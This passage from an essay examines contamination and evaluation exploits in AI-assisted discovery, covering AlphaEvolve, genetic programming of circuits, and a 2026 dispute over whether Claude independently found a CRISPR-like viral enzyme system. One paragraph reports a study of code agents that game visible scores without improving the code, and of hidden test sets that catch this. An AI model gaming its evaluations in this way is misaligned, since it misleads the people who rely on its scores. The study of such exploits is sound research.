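Someone has to think of such repairs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that specialists spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many details of an experiment became clear only after the first results. Koza's group had much the same experience with amplifiers. It is hard to tell from a finished evaluator how many earlier versions the search exploited.

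Researchers can also measure the damage from an exploit without knowing what the exploit is. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies thousands of attempts by language-model agents to speed up kernels and algorithms. The agents see their scores on one set of tasks, while the researchers keep another set hidden. If the visible score rises and the hidden one doesn't, the agent has improved its score without improving the code.

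Uhlich and colleagues used a mild form of this check. The median reward was about 0.81 on the flowers that guided the search and about 0.77 on the validation flowers, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to the 90 training flowers. But hidden tasks catch only exploits that fail on them. If the same flawed evaluator scores every task, a candidate that reads the correct answer from memory will do equally well on all of them.

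### The dispute over a viral enzyme system

Contamination can also involve unpublished work, as a dispute from September 2026 shows. The AI company Anthropic announced on September 23 that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. This wasn't evolutionary search, because the agents weren't breeding candidates, but it raises the same question of whether the discovery was independent.

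Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a search in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours through a database of DNA sequences. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. From these they selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of these 20 systems combines a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

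Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed. He had described the same pattern in unpublished work, and he told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." He had used Claude extensively while writing up that work, so his private account contained drafts and analyses.

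Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on much more human direction and earlier knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic denies any connection with his conversations. The company said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to a New York Times report on the dispute, which The Irish Times reprinted in 2026.

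Anthropic's best evidence is its record of the search. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude identified the system by examining the DNA directly and recognizing the unusual repeats. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If so, Claude found the repeats in the data and did not need to recall them from memory. But the record can't fully rule out that training influenced which enzymes seemed worth a closer look.

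The claim that the system needed little human direction is harder to assess. The researchers chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, which excluded most of biology from the search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Genetic programming raises the same issue, because whoever chooses the building blocks and the fitness measure does part of the inventing.

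Some biologists also doubt that much was discovered. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy compared with working out what it does. But Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

Even if the two findings are the same, independent discovery is quite plausible. The repeats are in the DNA, and anyone who examines that stretch of sequence closely can see them. A circuit problem usually has many solutions, so it needs more explanation when two people arrive at the same complicated circuit than when two people notice the same object. Outsiders can't compare the findings properly until Mestre publishes his.

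Comparing dates could resolve part of the dispute. If the model's training data ended before Mestre first uploaded his analyses, the model can't have learned the pattern from them. Anthropic could also repeat the search with an older model trained before the uploads. If that model found the repeats, it would show that a model can find them without his work. A failure would be hard to interpret because the older model may just be less capable.

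### Keeping the answer out of the training data

Researchers could keep a model from seeing a patented circuit by training it only on text from before the inventors filed their application. This would hardly work for Campbell's filter, because the model would have to write a netlist for SPICE, which appeared more than 50 years after the patent. It is more realistic for the six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, because engineers had published plenty of netlists and textbooks by the late 1990s, although perhaps not enough to train a very capable model.

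Uhlich and colleagues couldn't control the training data of the existing models they used, so they chose a task without a known solution. This tests whether the search can produce something new, but not whether it can rediscover an established circuit.

Their software allows another test because it can run with or without the language model, with everything else unchanged. Researchers could give both versions the specification for Campbell's filter, permit only inductors and capacitors, run each version 20 times and count the runs that produce a ladder circuit. If 3 runs without the model and 16 runs with it produced a ladder, most of the matches would be due to the model.

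Those extra matches could still come from better search rather than recall. To tell which, the researchers could add to the score the penalty on Campbell's features that Koza's group used in 1999, leave the penalty out of the problem statement, and record what the model proposes before selection. The model should move away from ladders after a few rounds if it works from the scores, but keep proposing them if it relies on its training data.
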